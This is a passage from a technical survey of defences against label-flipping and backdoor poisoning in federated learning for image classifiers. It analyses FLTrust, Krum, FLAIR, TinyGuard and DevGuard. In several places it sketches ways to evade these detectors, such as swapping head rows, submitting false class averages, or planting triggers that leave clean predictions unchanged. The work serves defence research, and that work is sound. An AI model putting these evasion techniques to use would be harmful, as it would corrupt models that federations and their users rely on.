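where $\Delta_{k,l}$ is client $k$'s update to that row. $I_l$ is 1 minus the average cosine similarity between the clients' updates and their mean, so it grows as clients pull the row in different directions.

The server fits a Gaussian mixture model to the clients' updates to the two highest-scoring rows. The model describes the clients as two overlapping bell-shaped clusters and gives each client a probability of belonging to either, whereas k-means would assign it to one. The server treats the denser cluster as poisoned and leaves its members out of the average.

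Relying on density alone is risky when honest clients have similar data. In whole-model tests by Jebreel and colleagues on IID handwritten digits, honest clients were so similar that FoolsGold penalized them and let the attack succeed almost every time. FedTrident avoided this problem on the road images, where its ASR stayed between 3.4% and 3.9% from $\alpha = 1$ to fully IID data. It may do worse on simpler images, or with data more skewed than $\alpha = 1$, the most uneven split in those tests.

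Detection is the first of FedTrident's three parts. The server also keeps a rating for each client, which starts at 0.80 and rises by 0.05 whenever the client passes. Each flag lowers the rating by 0.15 times the number of flags the client has received in a row. Three in a row lower it by 0.15 + 0.30 + 0.45 = 0.90, enough to exclude a new client permanently. A client can recover from an occasional mistaken flag, but an honest client whose unusual data get it flagged every time is excluded as quickly as an attacker. After an exclusion, the server subtracts the client's past updates from the model. If it has labelled test images, it can also reject any new global model that suddenly does worse on the suspected source class.

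Liu and Papadimitratos trained six kinds of model in full on three road tasks, with 100 clients, 30 of them malicious, and 20 taking part in each round. On average, the attack raised the attack success rate (ASR) under FedAvg from 5.2% to about 41%, and FedTrident reduced it to 3.4%. FedTrident also worked on a task with 27 classes, where ASR averaged 0.6%, and against attackers who changed their target class after ten rounds.

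Clustering accounted for only part of this result. The researchers also ran three of the networks with detection alone, and ASR averaged 10.4% over the three tasks. Permanently excluding clients reduced it to 5.8%, and subtracting their past updates reduced it further to 3.1%. Detection based on a single round's trace evidently misses a fair number of attackers, or misses a few often enough to raise ASR. The study's four metrics all describe the global model, so they don't show how many honest cars the server excluded.

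FedTrident's average recall on the source class was 81.1%, even higher than the 76.3% FedAvg reached without any attack, although its overall accuracy was 1.2 points lower. For ResNet-18 on the friction task, recall was 72.3% without an attack, 75.0% with detection and exclusion, and 88.0% once the server also subtracted past updates. The subtraction step may overcorrect, in which case part of the low ASR comes from the model leaning towards the source class rather than from finding more attackers.

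### Bias Outlier Detection

Wilkerson, Lama and colleagues, in *Efficient Backdoor Defense for Federated Learning with Partial Model Inspection*, proposed a much simpler detector in 2025. Bias Outlier Detection ignores the weights and examines only the last layer's biases. In an AlexNet-style network for CIFAR-10, these are ten of 537,610 parameters. For each client, the server computes the minimum, maximum, standard deviation and skewness (a measure of asymmetry) of the ten bias updates. It then accepts a client only if

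- its minimum is above the 75th percentile of all clients' minimums,
- its maximum is below the median of their maximums, and
- its standard deviation or its skewness is below the corresponding median.

The server averages the accepted clients and discards the others. The cut-offs come from the current round, so they adapt to the data.

The first condition accepts only clients above the 75th percentile, so the server discards at least three quarters of them in every round, even without an attack. If a tenth of the clients are malicious, the FPR is at least 72%, and it is that low only if every accepted client is honest and the other two conditions reject nobody. With ten clients, one of them malicious, at most three can pass, so the server loses at least six of the nine honest ones. Wilkerson and colleagues acknowledge that their method may exclude some benign updates, but they judge it by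 accuracy and ASR. They say the bound is there to remove abnormally large negative values, but a bound at the 25th percentile would also do that and would let three quarters of the clients through.

The rule also favours honest clients whose biases hardly moved. The entries of a bias gradient always add up to zero, so a client whose minimum is close to zero tends to have a small maximum as well. The labels of these clients already match the head's predictions on average, so the head probably learns the least from them.

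In the experiments, whole models were trained on backdoored data, and 10% of clients were malicious. On CIFAR-10, the attackers added a plus sign to images of dogs and labelled them as horses. In the last row of the table, four attackers each used a part of the plus sign. All four rows are for IID data.

| Data and network | Clients | Accuracy, FedAvg | ASR, FedAvg | Accuracy, bias detector | ASR, bias detector |
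|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, AlexNet-style | 10 | 79.5% | 91.0% | 73.7% | 8.3% |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-9 | 10 | 85.1% | 43.2% | 77.9% | 12.4% |
| Fashion-MNIST, LeNet-style | 10 | 93.4% | 100.0% | 92.2% | 0.7% |
| CIFAR-10, AlexNet-style, split trigger | 40 | 78.7% | 66.0% | 72.8% | 4.5% |

The backdoor largely disappeared, but accuracy on CIFAR-10 fell by six to seven points, as might be expected when most of the training data go unused. Multi-Krum, a variant of Krum that averages several updates, did better against the split trigger, with 77.0% accuracy and an ASR of 4.9%. But it failed against the ordinary trigger on the same network, with an ASR of 99.8%.

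On non-IID data, the result depended on how many clients were malicious. The data were handwritten digits from 3,383 clients, of whom 33 took part in each round, and the attackers taught the model to read marked 1s as 7s. With 10% of clients malicious, the attack success rate (ASR) was 0.84% and accuracy was 94.2%, but with 30% malicious, ASR was 98.7%. In the paper's scatter plots, the honest and malicious clients' biases were already hard to separate on these data. Discarding most clients makes it more harmful to miss an attacker, because each attacker who passes the filter then has more influence. At most eight of the 33 clients can pass, and if three of those eight are malicious, they contribute 37.5% of the average, more than they would have with no filter.

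Combining the detector with a second defence, robust learning rate (RLR), solved this. For each parameter, RLR checks whether enough clients' updates point in the same direction, and reverses the step if they don't. With 30% attackers, the attack success rate was 99.9% with RLR alone and 1.5% with both defences, which together had 93.2% accuracy. The bias detector probably removed enough attackers to give the honest clients a clear majority on most parameters, though not enough to stop the backdoor by itself.

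### Where the trace is faint

Flipping only a few labels leaves a faint trace. In the sketch federation, one malicious client had 31 circles among about 1,200 training drawings. Relabelling them changed its first bias gradient by only 0.026 in each of the entries for the old and new labels. The initial head misclassified about one in ten of the clients' drawings, and these honest mistakes could easily hide a change of that size. For the three clients who together relabelled 888 circles, the average change was 0.21. The smaller attack was also harmless, but an attack that leaves a faint trace can still do harm. The trace depends on the flipped examples' share of the client's data, whereas the harm depends on their share of all examples of that class in the federation. If a disease makes up 1% of every hospital's records, flipping all of one hospital's cases moves its biases by just 0.01, even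 if that hospital has most of the federation's cases.

Jebreel and Domingo-Ferrer explain that backdoors are harder to trace than label flipping because the attacker also trains on clean examples with correct labels. If the attacker labels triggered cars as planes, the clean cars pull the "car" row back towards where honest clients' training would put it, which hides part of the change. In their whole-model tests, FL-Defender stopped this backdoor on IID CIFAR-10 data, but it and every other defence did poorly on non-IID data.

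That attack still had a single source class, as did the backdoors that Wilkerson and colleagues tested. The sketch federation's backdoor used drawings from all nine classes other than "donut". Relabelling 20% of a client's drawings lowered its "donut" bias gradient by 0.20 but raised the other nine by only about 0.02 each on average. A detector that looks for two disputed rows would probably find the "donut" row and pick the second almost at random. A detector that examined one row at a time might do better, because the target row would still carry a strong signal.

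An honest client that lacks a class can look like a malicious one. If it has no circles, it still pushes the "circle" row away from the images it has, because the head gives each of them some small probability of being a circle. A malicious client that has relabelled all its circles has no examples labelled "circle" either. Both have a positive gradient for that class, and the gradients differ only in size. The difference may be small if the attacker had few circles.

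Jebreel and colleagues studied the extreme case, in which each of 100 clients had a single digit and attackers relabelled 7s as 1s. In their whole-model experiment, the attackers formed a cluster next to the honest clients who had only 1s, since both groups were training the model to output "1". Splitting the clients in two no longer works in this case, so LFighter switches to HDBSCAN, which finds the number of clusters itself. If two clusters have the same largest row, the server drops the smaller one, along with any client that belongs to no cluster. This caught the attackers without flagging any honest clients. It requires fewer attackers than honest clients who hold the target class, and the server must establish that the data are this extreme. Clients can report their classes, possibly falsely, or the server can infer them from the signs of the bias gradients, which gave the wrong result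 for one of the five labels in the sketch test.

### What carries over to a head trained alone

The experiments for all five detectors trained whole models. The gradient formula also applies when clients train only the head, because it involves only the last layer. Freezing the backbone makes the comparison cleaner, since $h$ stays fixed and honest clients' rows differ only because their data differ.

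Two other features of head-only training should help the server. The head often starts from an already accurate model, so honest clients have small gradients and flipped labels produce unusually large ones from the first round. The attacker also has to put the whole backdoor, including the large weights that a weak trigger requires, into $W$ and $b$, which the server can inspect.

LFighter's advantage over simpler defences, however, may not carry over to head-only training. It did well partly because the other defences examined all 11 million parameters, where the honest and poisoned gradients were only 0.41° apart. In the output layer alone, they were 69° apart. When the server receives only heads, every detector works without the irrelevant layers, and with ten classes the two disputed rows make up a fifth of the head. Median-based rules and Krum might then do much better than they did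 in these comparisons.

The same weaknesses remain when the backbone is frozen. Honest mistakes, rare classes and missing classes affect the last layer just as they do when the whole model is trained, and a bound at the 75th percentile still discards three quarters of the clients. Perifanis and Pavlidis ran the closest thing to a head-only test of these traces. Under both label flipping and the backdoor, malicious clients' updates were on average less similar to a trusted update than honest clients' updates were.

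## Do defences based on the distance or direction of updates still work?

Many defences against poisoning treat each update as a single vector. They measure how far apart the clients' vectors are or which way they point, and ignore which class each weight belongs to. In their *FedRACE* slides, Yan and colleagues argue that such defences, including Krum and FLTrust, become less effective when the backbone is frozen.

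### Krum and FLTrust

Krum uses distances. If at most $f$ of $n$ clients are malicious, the server gives client $k$ the score

$$K_k = \sum_{j \in N_k} \lVert \Delta_j - \Delta_k \rVert^2,$$

where $N_k$ contains the $n - f - 2$ clients whose updates are closest to client $k$'s. It applies the update with the lowest score and discards the rest. With ten clients and $f = 3$, each score is the sum of five squared distances. Multi-Krum instead averages several low-scoring updates.

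Cao, Fang and colleagues (2020), in *FLTrust*, replaced comparison among clients with comparison against a trusted reference. In every round, the server trains its own copy of the model on the root dataset, just as a client would, and obtains an update $\Delta_0$. It then computes a trust score for each client, rescales the client's update to the length of $\Delta_0$, and takes a weighted average:

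$$s_k = \max\!\left(0,\ \frac{\Delta_k \cdot \Delta_0}{\lVert \Delta_k\rVert\,\lVert \Delta_0\rVert}\right), \qquad \tilde\Delta_k = \frac{\lVert \Delta_0\rVert}{\lVert \Delta_k\rVert}\,\Delta_k, \qquad \theta_{t+1} = \theta_t + \frac{\sum_k s_k \tilde\Delta_k}{\sum_k s_k}.$$

The trust score is the cosine similarity between the client's update and the server's, with negative values set to zero, so an update more than 90° away from the server's gets no weight. Rescaling defeats model replacement, which depends on sending a very large update. Sample counts do not appear in the formula, so a client gains nothing by exaggerating how much data it has.

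When the whole model was trained on handwritten digits, FLTrust kept the error rate at 4% even when 60% of clients were malicious and used an attack designed against FLTrust. An attack designed against Krum raised Krum's error rate from 10% to 90%.

### What freezing the backbone changes

The server can subtract the head it sent out from the head each client returned and apply either the distance or the direction formula to the result. The claim in the slides that these defences fail because there are no gradient signals is therefore wrong if taken literally.

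The server loses any trace that an attack would have left in the backbone. But the LFighter measurements suggest that this matters little, because the rest of the network mostly hid the difference visible in the output layer.

FLTrust's guarantee also suits a head better than a full network. Cao and colleagues proved a limit on how far attackers can push the model from its optimum, assuming a strongly convex loss (one with a single, well-defined minimum). Deep networks don't meet this assumption, but a linear head trained with cross-entropy and some weight decay does. The limit also tightens as the number of trained parameters falls. However, the proof assumes that the root data and every client's data come from the same distribution, so it doesn't cover non-IID clients.

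The slides' point about non-IID data is more convincing. Suppose seven honest clients have such different data that their updates, each of length 1, are at right angles to one another. The squared distance between any two is 2, so each honest client's Krum score, summed over its five nearest neighbours, is 5 × 2 = 10. Three attackers all submit the average of the honest updates plus a poisoned component of length 1.5, at right angles to the honest updates. Each attacker is at distance zero from the other two and at a squared distance of about 3.1 from each honest client, so it scores 3 × 3.1 = 9.3. Because the lowest score wins, the server picks the poisoned update and discards all seven honest ones. If the honest updates had been nearly identical, their scores would have been close to zero and the attack would have failed.

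FLTrust works better on the same ten updates. If $\Delta_0$ points in the direction of the honest average, each honest client has a trust score of 0.38 and each attacker 0.24. FLTrust excludes no one, but it weakens the attack because the attackers get 22% of the weight and rescaling removes the advantage of their longer updates.

This example does not depend on a frozen backbone. Non-IID data also make Krum vulnerable when the whole model is trained, and freezing the backbone would make Krum more vulnerable only if it made honest updates more varied relative to malicious ones.

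### FLTrust in the sketch experiment

Perifanis and Pavlidis tested FLTrust on heads. Their root dataset had 1,000 drawings, 100 per class, taken from the data used to fine-tune the model centrally. They used the same clients and attackers as in their runs without a defence, and again trained for 50 rounds. The trust scores below are averages over all rounds.

| Attack | Malicious clients | Honest trust | Malicious trust | Malicious weight, FedAvg | Malicious weight, FLTrust | ASR, FedAvg | ASR, FLTrust |
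|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Label flipping | 1 of 10 | 0.387 | 0.234 | 9.8% | 6.3% | 0.60% | 0.60% |
| Label flipping | 3 of 10 | 0.413 | 0.227 | 34.3% | 19.0% | 12.60% | 0.80% |
| Label flipping | 5 of 10 | 0.429 | 0.285 | 50.1% | 39.8% | 0.60% | 0.60% |
| Label flipping | 10 of 10 | n/a | 0.230 | 100% | 100% | 97.80% | 97.80% |
| Backdoor | 1 of 10 | 0.385 | 0.187 | 9.8% | 5.1% | 0.73% | 0.62% |
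| Backdoor | 3 of 10 | 0.419 | 0.219 | 34.3% | 18.2% | 21.87% | 1.76% |
| Backdoor | 5 of 10 | 0.429 | 0.159 | 50.1% | 26.6% | 31.27% | 4.02% |
| Backdoor | 10 of 10 | n/a | 0.250 | 100% | 100% | 54.71% | 50.20% |

FLTrust stopped the only successful label-flipping attack by a minority of clients, and most of the backdoor's effect. Without an attack, its accuracy was within 0.04 points of FedAvg's. With up to five attackers, its accuracy stayed within 0.2 points of the unattacked level. The claim that FLTrust loses effectiveness on frozen backbones is therefore too strong, at least for attackers who poison their data and then train as instructed. Perifanis and Pavlidis did not test Krum or attackers who adapt to FLTrust.

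The backdoor's ASR fell by much more than the attackers' weight did. Perifanis and Pavlidis infer that rescaling also mattered, because it stops a malicious update from gaining influence by being longer. Another likely reason is that ASR does not rise in proportion to weight. Under FedAvg, an attacker with 9.8% of the weight had almost no success, so cutting the weight of three attackers to 18.2% may have been enough to prevent most of the backdoor's success. Running the experiment with rescaling alone would separate the two effects.

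FLTrust did not detect the attackers, however. Every client had a positive trust score in every round, so the server never excluded anyone. If a score of zero counts as a flag, both the TPR and the FPR were 0%. Malicious updates kept positive scores because most of the attackers' training data was clean (80% in the backdoor attack and at least 64% in label flipping). On those clean examples, the attackers trained the head the same way as honest clients.

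A server could flag clients with low scores instead. A cut-off of 0.3 would separate the honest and malicious averages in every run that had both. But an honest client with an unusual mix of classes could score below 0.3 even when the honest average is above it, so the averages aren't enough to work out how many honest clients the server would wrongly flag.

### Defences late in training

These defences may also fail late in training, when updates become small. Che, Wang and colleagues (2026) call this "late-stage failure" in *Secure-CHG*. They tested Multi-Krum with 20% of clients relabelling cats as dogs. It worked for about 20 rounds, but the attack success rate (ASR) averaged 41.97% over the next 30. They conclude that nearly half of the malicious updates escaped detection. However, ASR measures the model's mistakes, so Multi-Krum could have missed a different share of the malicious updates.

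Head-only training often starts from a model that is already accurate, so it may be in this late stage from the first round. Shrinking every update by the same factor doesn't change the cosine similarities or the order of Krum's scores, so small updates alone are not a problem. The difficulty arises if honest updates become random noise around zero while attackers keep theirs equally small, and Che and colleagues assume both.

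They list FLTrust among the defences that fail in this way, but the sketch experiment suggests otherwise. The head was close to its final accuracy from the start, yet honest updates had an average trust score of 0.38 without an attack, whereas pure noise would have scored close to zero. Non-IID data may explain this, because each client's data keep pulling the head in a consistent direction even when the shared model has stopped improving.

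FLTrust weakened somewhat over time with five attackers, as the backdoor's ASR rose from 3.0% at round 40 to 4.0% at round 50. A small malicious contribution in every round can add up, and 50 rounds are too few to show where the increase would stop.

Che and colleagues propose using each client's training loss as an additional signal late in training. If an attacker's labels conflict with the shared model, its loss should stay high. But clients compute and report their own loss, so a malicious client could report a lower one.

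### Where the root dataset comes from

FLTrust requires little extra data or computation when the provider has already fine-tuned the model on its own data. In the sketch experiment, the provider needed to keep only one in 40 of its training drawings, and training the reference head added 6.4% to the running time. A provider without such data may be able to collect enough by hand. Cao and colleagues consider about 100 examples sufficient, and mention that Google had employees type on Gboard to create a root dataset for next-word prediction.

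Collecting a root dataset is harder when the provider downloads a pretrained backbone and has no examples of the task, or when labelling requires a specialist, as with medical scans. *FLAIR* (Sharma, Chen and colleagues) argues that nobody could realistically collect one for clients with private, non-IID data. The sketch experiment is a counterexample, though an easy one, since the root drawings and the clients' drawings came from the same public collection.

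Providers often use federated learning because the clients have data that the provider lacks. Suppose hospitals join a federation to learn about a disease that is missing from the root dataset. Training on the root data pushes that disease's row of $W$ away from every image, while hospitals with cases push it towards theirs. This difference lowers the trust scores of the hospitals that have the data the federation needs. Cao and colleagues found that FLTrust works as long as the root data do not differ too much from the clients' overall data.

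The root data must also be clean. If someone poisoned the data used for central fine-tuning, a root dataset drawn from that data could contain the same poison, and the server would then favour clients whose updates agree with the poisoned data.

### FLAIR and FedRoLA

*FedRACE* compares its method with two defences that need no root dataset. One is FLAIR (Sharma et al., 2023), which gives each client a flip-score. To calculate it, the server finds the parameters that the client moved in the opposite direction to the last global step, then adds up the squares of those changes. Attackers who try to drive the model away from its optimum have high flip-scores at first. Once the attackers succeed, honest clients have high scores because they are trying to reverse the damage.

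The server therefore penalizes both the $c$ highest and the $c$ lowest scores in each round, where $c$ is the assumed maximum number of attackers. With ten clients and $c = 3$, six clients lose 0.4 reputation points each and the other four gain 0.6, even if all ten are honest. The server keeps 99% of each client's reputation from one round to the next and converts the totals into weights with softmax. A client with five more points than another gets about 148 times the weight ($e^5$), so an honest client with persistently unusual updates can lose almost all its influence.

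FedRoLA, introduced in *Robust Federated Learning Against Model Poisoning via Layer-based Aggregation* by Yan, Wang and colleagues, is an earlier defence by *FedRACE*'s first author. The server computes a similarity index for every client in every layer and treats high values as suspicious. It starts with a cut-off of 0.9 and lowers it in steps of 0.1 until it flags at least one client, but never accepts a result that flags half the clients or more. The server then looks for clients flagged in every layer and, if there are none, reduces the number of layers required.

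FedRoLA uses a vote across layers, which isn't possible with a single linear head. The researchers tested the effect of removing the vote by treating a whole model as one layer. PCSI, the version of FedRoLA that needs more computation, lost little accuracy. LASI, the version that needs less, fell from 47.8% to 43.8% accuracy in one test of next-character prediction. The researchers warn that false positives become more likely without the vote.

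Their main experiments trained whole models. A quarter of the clients were malicious, and 32 of the 128 clients took part in each round. They also tested CosDefense, a defence from *Secure Federated Learning Against Model Poisoning Attacks via Client Filtering* (Yaldiz, 2023) that examines only the last layer. It compares each client's update with the global model's weights and flags clients whose similarity is far above average. The table gives results on CIFAR-10 for two untargeted attacks, Min-Max and MPHM, when the attackers could see the honest updates.

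| Defence | FPR, Min-Max | TPR, Min-Max | FPR, MPHM | TPR, MPHM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Multi-Krum | 43% | 72% | 41% | 34% |
| FLTrust | 23% | 89% | 22% | 48% |
| FLAIR | 46% | 88% | 48% | 37% |
| CosDefense | 40% | 55% | 71% | 35% |
| FedRoLA (PCSI) | 4% | 92% | 3% | 88% |

Multi-Krum, FLAIR and CosDefense flagged a larger share of honest clients than of malicious ones under MPHM. CosDefense's poor results suggest that looking only at the last layer is not enough, although the problem may instead be that it compares updates with the global weights. FLTrust caught many attackers here but none in the sketch experiment, probably because these attacks push against the honest direction, which can make the cosine with the server's update negative. The malicious clients in the sketch experiment had mostly clean data, so their updates probably still resembled the server's.

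In the *FedRACE* tests, backdoors reached an ASR of up to 40% under FLAIR and FedRoLA. This is a serious failure, but freezing the backbone may not be the cause. Sharma and colleagues built FLAIR for untargeted attacks, and Yan and colleagues did not test FedRoLA against backdoors. An attacker who strengthens a backdoor slowly and steadily does not need to reverse the global model's direction, so the attacker's flip-score in FLAIR may never look unusual. Showing that the frozen backbone is responsible would require running the same backdoors against the same defences while training the whole model.

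### Tests on low-rank adapters

Recent experiments with low-rank adapters (LoRA) offer some indirect evidence. LoRA freezes a layer's original weights and trains a small correction, the product $BA$ of two narrow matrices. Clients send only these matrices, so the server again sees a small part of the model, though usually not just the head.

*Heterogeneity-Oblivious Robust Federated Learning* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2025) puts adapters in the first layer and the classifier. Its defence, Horus, detects attackers from $A$ alone, because using $B$, which varied widely among honest clients, risked false positives. Horus had the highest accuracy in 49 of 54 combinations of dataset, attack and non-IID split. With relabelled CIFAR-10 data at $\alpha = 0.1$, its accuracy was 44.7%, compared with 30.7% for Krum and 38.1% for the trimmed mean, which drops the extreme values of each parameter before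 averaging.

In another of their tests, which is more relevant to frozen backbones, the defence worked better when clients shared less of the model. Accuracy under attack was 12.9 points higher when clients shared all the parameters of just the first layer and the classifier than when they shared every layer. But Horus doesn't transfer directly to a linear head, which has no separate $A$ and $B$. Its suggested cut-off is also crude, because the server flags only clients above the 95th percentile. With the ten clients in these experiments, that normally means flagging exactly one. Two were malicious, so with that cut-off the TPR could not exceed 50% in any round.

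Mahdavi, Zamanifar and Aghapour (2026) tested their detector, TinyGuard, on a vision transformer with adapters. There were 50 clients, 20% of them malicious, and they trained 220,000 of the model's 22 million parameters (1%). TinyGuard reduces each update to a short list of statistics, such as its length, its skewness and the share of values near zero, and flags clients far from the median. Averaged over four attacks, accuracy was 69.9% with TinyGuard, 63.5% with Krum and 70.4% with the trimmed mean, so a simple rule could match a purpose-built detector. Krum's lowest accuracy was 56.2%, against flipped labels, where the trimmed mean reached 71.6%. However, the comparison omits plain FedAvg under attack, so it is unclear how much any of these defences helped. None of the attacks was a backdoor.

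TinyGuard's detection results are hard to interpret. In separate tests on handwritten digits, Mahdavi and colleagues report a precision of about 0.80, which should mean that four in five flagged clients were malicious. The figure barely changed when they quadrupled the cut-off. With 20% of clients malicious, a detector that flagged nobody would also classify 80% of clients correctly, so the reported figure may be overall accuracy rather than precision.

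A simple counterexample for a linear head contradicts their conclusion that an attacker cannot both evade TinyGuard and poison the model effectively. An attacker trains honestly, then swaps the "circle" and "donut" rows of the update, along with the two bias entries. Every statistic stays the same, because none of them depends on the order of the numbers within a layer. But the update now pushes the "donut" row towards circles and the "circle" row towards donuts.

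## How can a server score a client by its predictions for each class?

An attacker who swaps the "circle" and "donut" rows of an update can evade TinyGuard. But the server can detect the swap by running the resulting head on a circle, because that head gives "circle" a lower probability than the honest clients' heads do.

Head-only training makes this check easy. All clients use the same frozen backbone, so the server can test every head fairly on the same embedding. The server doesn't need an image, since a head accepts any vector of the right length. In the sketch federation, running one head on one embedding takes 12,800 multiplications, which is negligible. The methods differ mainly in where the reference inputs come from and how they turn the predictions into a score for each client.

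### Generalized linear models and deviance

FedRACE takes its score from classical statistics. A generalized linear model (GLM) computes a weighted sum of its inputs and applies a fixed function to get the expected outcome. Linear regression uses the sum directly, and logistic regression converts it into a probability. A softmax head on frozen embeddings is a GLM for choosing among several classes. A network trained as a whole isn't a GLM, because training also changes the features that go into the sum.

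Deviance measures how badly a GLM fits the data. It compares the model's log-likelihood $\ell$, the logarithm of the probability that the model gave to what actually happened, with that of a saturated model, which has enough parameters to fit every observation perfectly:

$$D = 2(\ell_{\text{sat}} - \ell).$$

In linear regression, this is the sum of squared errors divided by the variance of the noise. In classification, a label is usually one-hot, meaning a list with 1 for the labelled class and 0 for all the others. The model gives the label $y$ a likelihood of

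$$\prod_c p_c^{\mathbf{1}[y=c]} = p_y,$$

because every factor except the labelled class's is 1. The saturated model gives the label a probability of 1, whose logarithm is zero, so

$$D = 2(\ln 1 - \ln p_y) = -2\ln p_y.$$

Deviance is 0.02 when the head gives the right class a probability of 0.99, 1.39 at 0.5 and 9.21 at 0.01. Deviance is twice the cross-entropy loss, so both rank heads in the same order.

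Yan and colleagues present statistical interpretability as an advantage of their approach. If the model is correct and there are many observations for each input, the deviance roughly follows a chi-squared distribution, so a statistician can look up how large a deviance to expect by chance alone. This approximation fails for single one-hot labels, so a deviance of 5 on one reference input has no fixed meaning. FedRACE instead sets its cut-off from the clients' own scores and repeats the test on random subsets.

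### HStat-Net

In FedRACE, the head does not sit directly on the backbone. A component called HStat-Net (Hierarchical Statistical Network) puts a trainable projection layer $s$ between them:

$$x \;\to\; f(x) \;\to\; s(f(x)) \;\to\; W s(f(x)) + b.$$

The backbone $f$ is a frozen model such as CLIP, which OpenAI trained to match images with their captions. The projection turns the backbone's output into a shorter vector in which the classes should be easier to separate.

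Training alternates between two phases. In the first, the projection stays fixed and the head trains with cross-entropy, as usual. In the second, the head stays fixed and the projection trains with a triplet loss. This loss uses three examples at a time: an anchor $a$, another example $a^+$ of the same class, and an example $a^-$ of a different class. In its usual form, it is

$$\max\!\big(0,\ \lVert s_a - s_{a^+}\rVert^2 - \lVert s_a - s_{a^-}\rVert^2 + m\big),$$

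where $s_a$ is the projected embedding of the anchor and $m$ is a margin. Suppose the anchor is a circle, at a squared distance of 1 from another circle and 1.5 from a donut. With a margin of 1, the loss is 0.5, so training pulls the circles together and pushes the donut away. The loss reaches zero once the donut is farther away than the other circle by at least the margin. Repeated over many triplets, this gathers each class into a compact group.

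An attacker can also poison the projection. If a malicious client relabels its circles as donuts, the triplet loss pulls their projected embeddings towards those of real donuts. A nonlinear projection could also make backdoors easier by combining features into a detector for the trigger, which would undo part of the protection that freezing provides. A linear projection followed by a linear head is still a linear function of the frozen features, so it can't carry any backdoor that a plain linear head couldn't. The slides don't specify which kind FedRACE uses.

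### DevGuard's score

DevGuard, FedRACE's detector, runs on the server. It feeds what the slides call global class representations to each client's head and examines the predictions. The natural reading is that there is one representative vector per class, and that the server records the probability $p_{k,c}$ that client $k$'s head gives to class $c$ when it receives that class's vector. (Adding up terms for all classes on a single input would make little sense, because a head that is confidently right gives every other class a probability near zero.)

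With $x_{k,c} = -2\ln p_{k,c}$ for the deviance on class $c$, the score on the slides is

$$D_k = \sum_c x_{k,c}\,\ln x_{k,c}.$$

A high score is meant to indicate that the client disagrees with the global consensus. The extra factor $\ln x$ gives more weight to classes on which the head does very badly. When $p$ falls from 0.1 to 0.01, the deviance doubles from 4.6 to 9.2, while the term in the sum nearly triples, from 7.0 to 20.4.

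For good predictions, however, the term can increase as the prediction improves. The derivative of $x\ln x$ is $\ln x + 1$, which is zero at $x = 1/e$, or $p = e^{-1/(2e)} \approx 0.83$. The term reaches its minimum of −0.37 there, then climbs back to zero as $p$ approaches 1. A head that is certain of the right answer therefore looks more suspicious than one that gives it a probability of 0.83.

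The next table applies plain deviance and the printed formula to four hypothetical heads with three classes.

| Head | $p$ for class 1 | $p$ for class 2 | $p$ for class 3 | Total deviance | Printed score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest, confident | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.06 | −0.24 |
| Honest, cautious | 0.83 | 0.83 | 0.83 | 1.12 | −1.10 |
| Backdoor | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.12 | −0.39 |
| Label flipping, class 1 to class 2 | 0.10 | 0.95 | 0.95 | 4.81 | 6.57 |

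On both scores, the label flipper stands out and the backdoored head falls between the two honest heads. The scores rank the two honest heads in opposite orders.

This disagreement matters more when there are many classes. With 100 classes, an honest head that gives each class 0.99 gets a printed score of −7.9. A label flipper that gives one class 0.10 and the other 99 classes 0.95 gets −16.1, so the honest client looks worse. Total deviance ranks the two correctly, with 2.0 for the honest head and 14.8 for the flipper.

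HStat-Net would make the problem worse. It is meant to make the classes linearly separable, and when they are, cross-entropy training keeps enlarging the head's weights and pushes the probabilities towards 1. Honest clients' heads would then be in the range where the printed score rises as the fit improves.

The formula may be a misprint, since it contradicts the statement on the same slide that higher values indicate a stronger deviation. Replacing $\ln x$ with $\ln(1+x)$ would keep the extra weight on very bad predictions, and the score would be zero for a perfect head and rise steadily from there. Either version fits the abstract's description of DevGuard, which is only that it evaluates "statistical deviance in class-level predictions".

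### Where the class representations come from

DevGuard's reliability depends on its reference vectors, but neither the slides nor the abstract specifies who supplies them. Several sources are possible, and they differ in how much a malicious client could interfere.

The safest option is for the server to compute each class's vector by averaging the embeddings of a few clean examples, because no client could then alter the vectors. The server would need a root dataset, as in FLTrust, but a small one might be enough because each class needs only a mean.

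A server without real examples could try to generate some. *A Vision-Language Pre-training Model-Guided Approach for Mitigating Backdoor Attacks in Federated Learning* (2025) builds a server dataset with multimodal language models and frequency analysis, without using any client's data. It uses the dataset to repair the global feature extractor, because backdoored examples distort its representations of the classes. A frozen backbone doesn't need this repair because the embedding of a clean image can't change, but the same kind of dataset could supply DevGuard's vectors.

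If the server can't obtain examples, clients could each send the average embedding of every class they have, and the server could combine these averages. Clients who only flip labels would then do limited harm. For example, suppose an honest client has the earlier head, with rows $(2,0,0)$ for "star" and $(0,2,0)$ for "donut", and the average star is $(3,1,0)$ and the average donut $(1,3,0)$. If attackers relabel as many stars as there are real donuts, the "donut" average moves to $(2,2,0)$. The honest head gives this vector a donut probability of only 0.5, which raises its deviance on that class from 0.04 to 1.39. The "star" average is still correct, because only honest clients contribute to it. The attackers' heads do badly on it, so their total deviance is probably still higher.

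But a malicious client can send false averages. With ten equally weighted clients, one attacker can send $(-17, 21, 0)$ as its average vector for stars, which moves the global star vector to exactly where the donuts are. It can move the donut vector to where the stars are in the same way. An honest head then has a total deviance of 16.1 on the two classes, while a head with the two rows swapped has 0.07. Vectors this extreme are easy to notice, and taking the median of each coordinate instead of the mean would stop a single attacker. Several attackers could still shift the vectors by smaller amounts.

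The projection layer can also make the scores misleading. If the class vectors are already projected, the server can feed them to the heads without running the clients' own projections. A client could then submit a normal head with a poisoned projection, and DevGuard wouldn't detect it, though this would matter only if the server averages the clients' projections as well as their heads. Honest clients could also score poorly, because each head is trained to work with its own client's projection. If training rotates the projected features and adjusts $W$ to match, the client's predictions stay the same, but its head gives different outputs on the global vectors. The server would avoid both problems by running unprojected class vectors through each client's projection and head together.

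Finally, a mean represents unusual members of a class poorly. An attack that relabels only Southwest Airlines planes as trucks, like the one tested against FL-PLAS, may barely change the prediction for the average aircraft. Using several reference vectors per class would help only if one of them resembles the targeted images.

### Backdoors that leave clean predictions unchanged

A successful backdoor changes predictions only when the trigger is present, so it is unclear how DevGuard could detect one from clean class representations. In the star-and-donut example, a trigger that adds 0.5 to the third feature works once the donut row's third weight is above 8. If the attacker sets this weight to 9, the triggered star $(3,1,0.5)$ scores 6.5 as a donut and 6 as a star. The third feature is zero in the clean vectors $(3,1,0)$ and $(1,3,0)$, so the new weight doesn't affect their scores. The backdoored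 head therefore gives them the same probabilities as the clean head, and any score computed from those probabilities is also the same.

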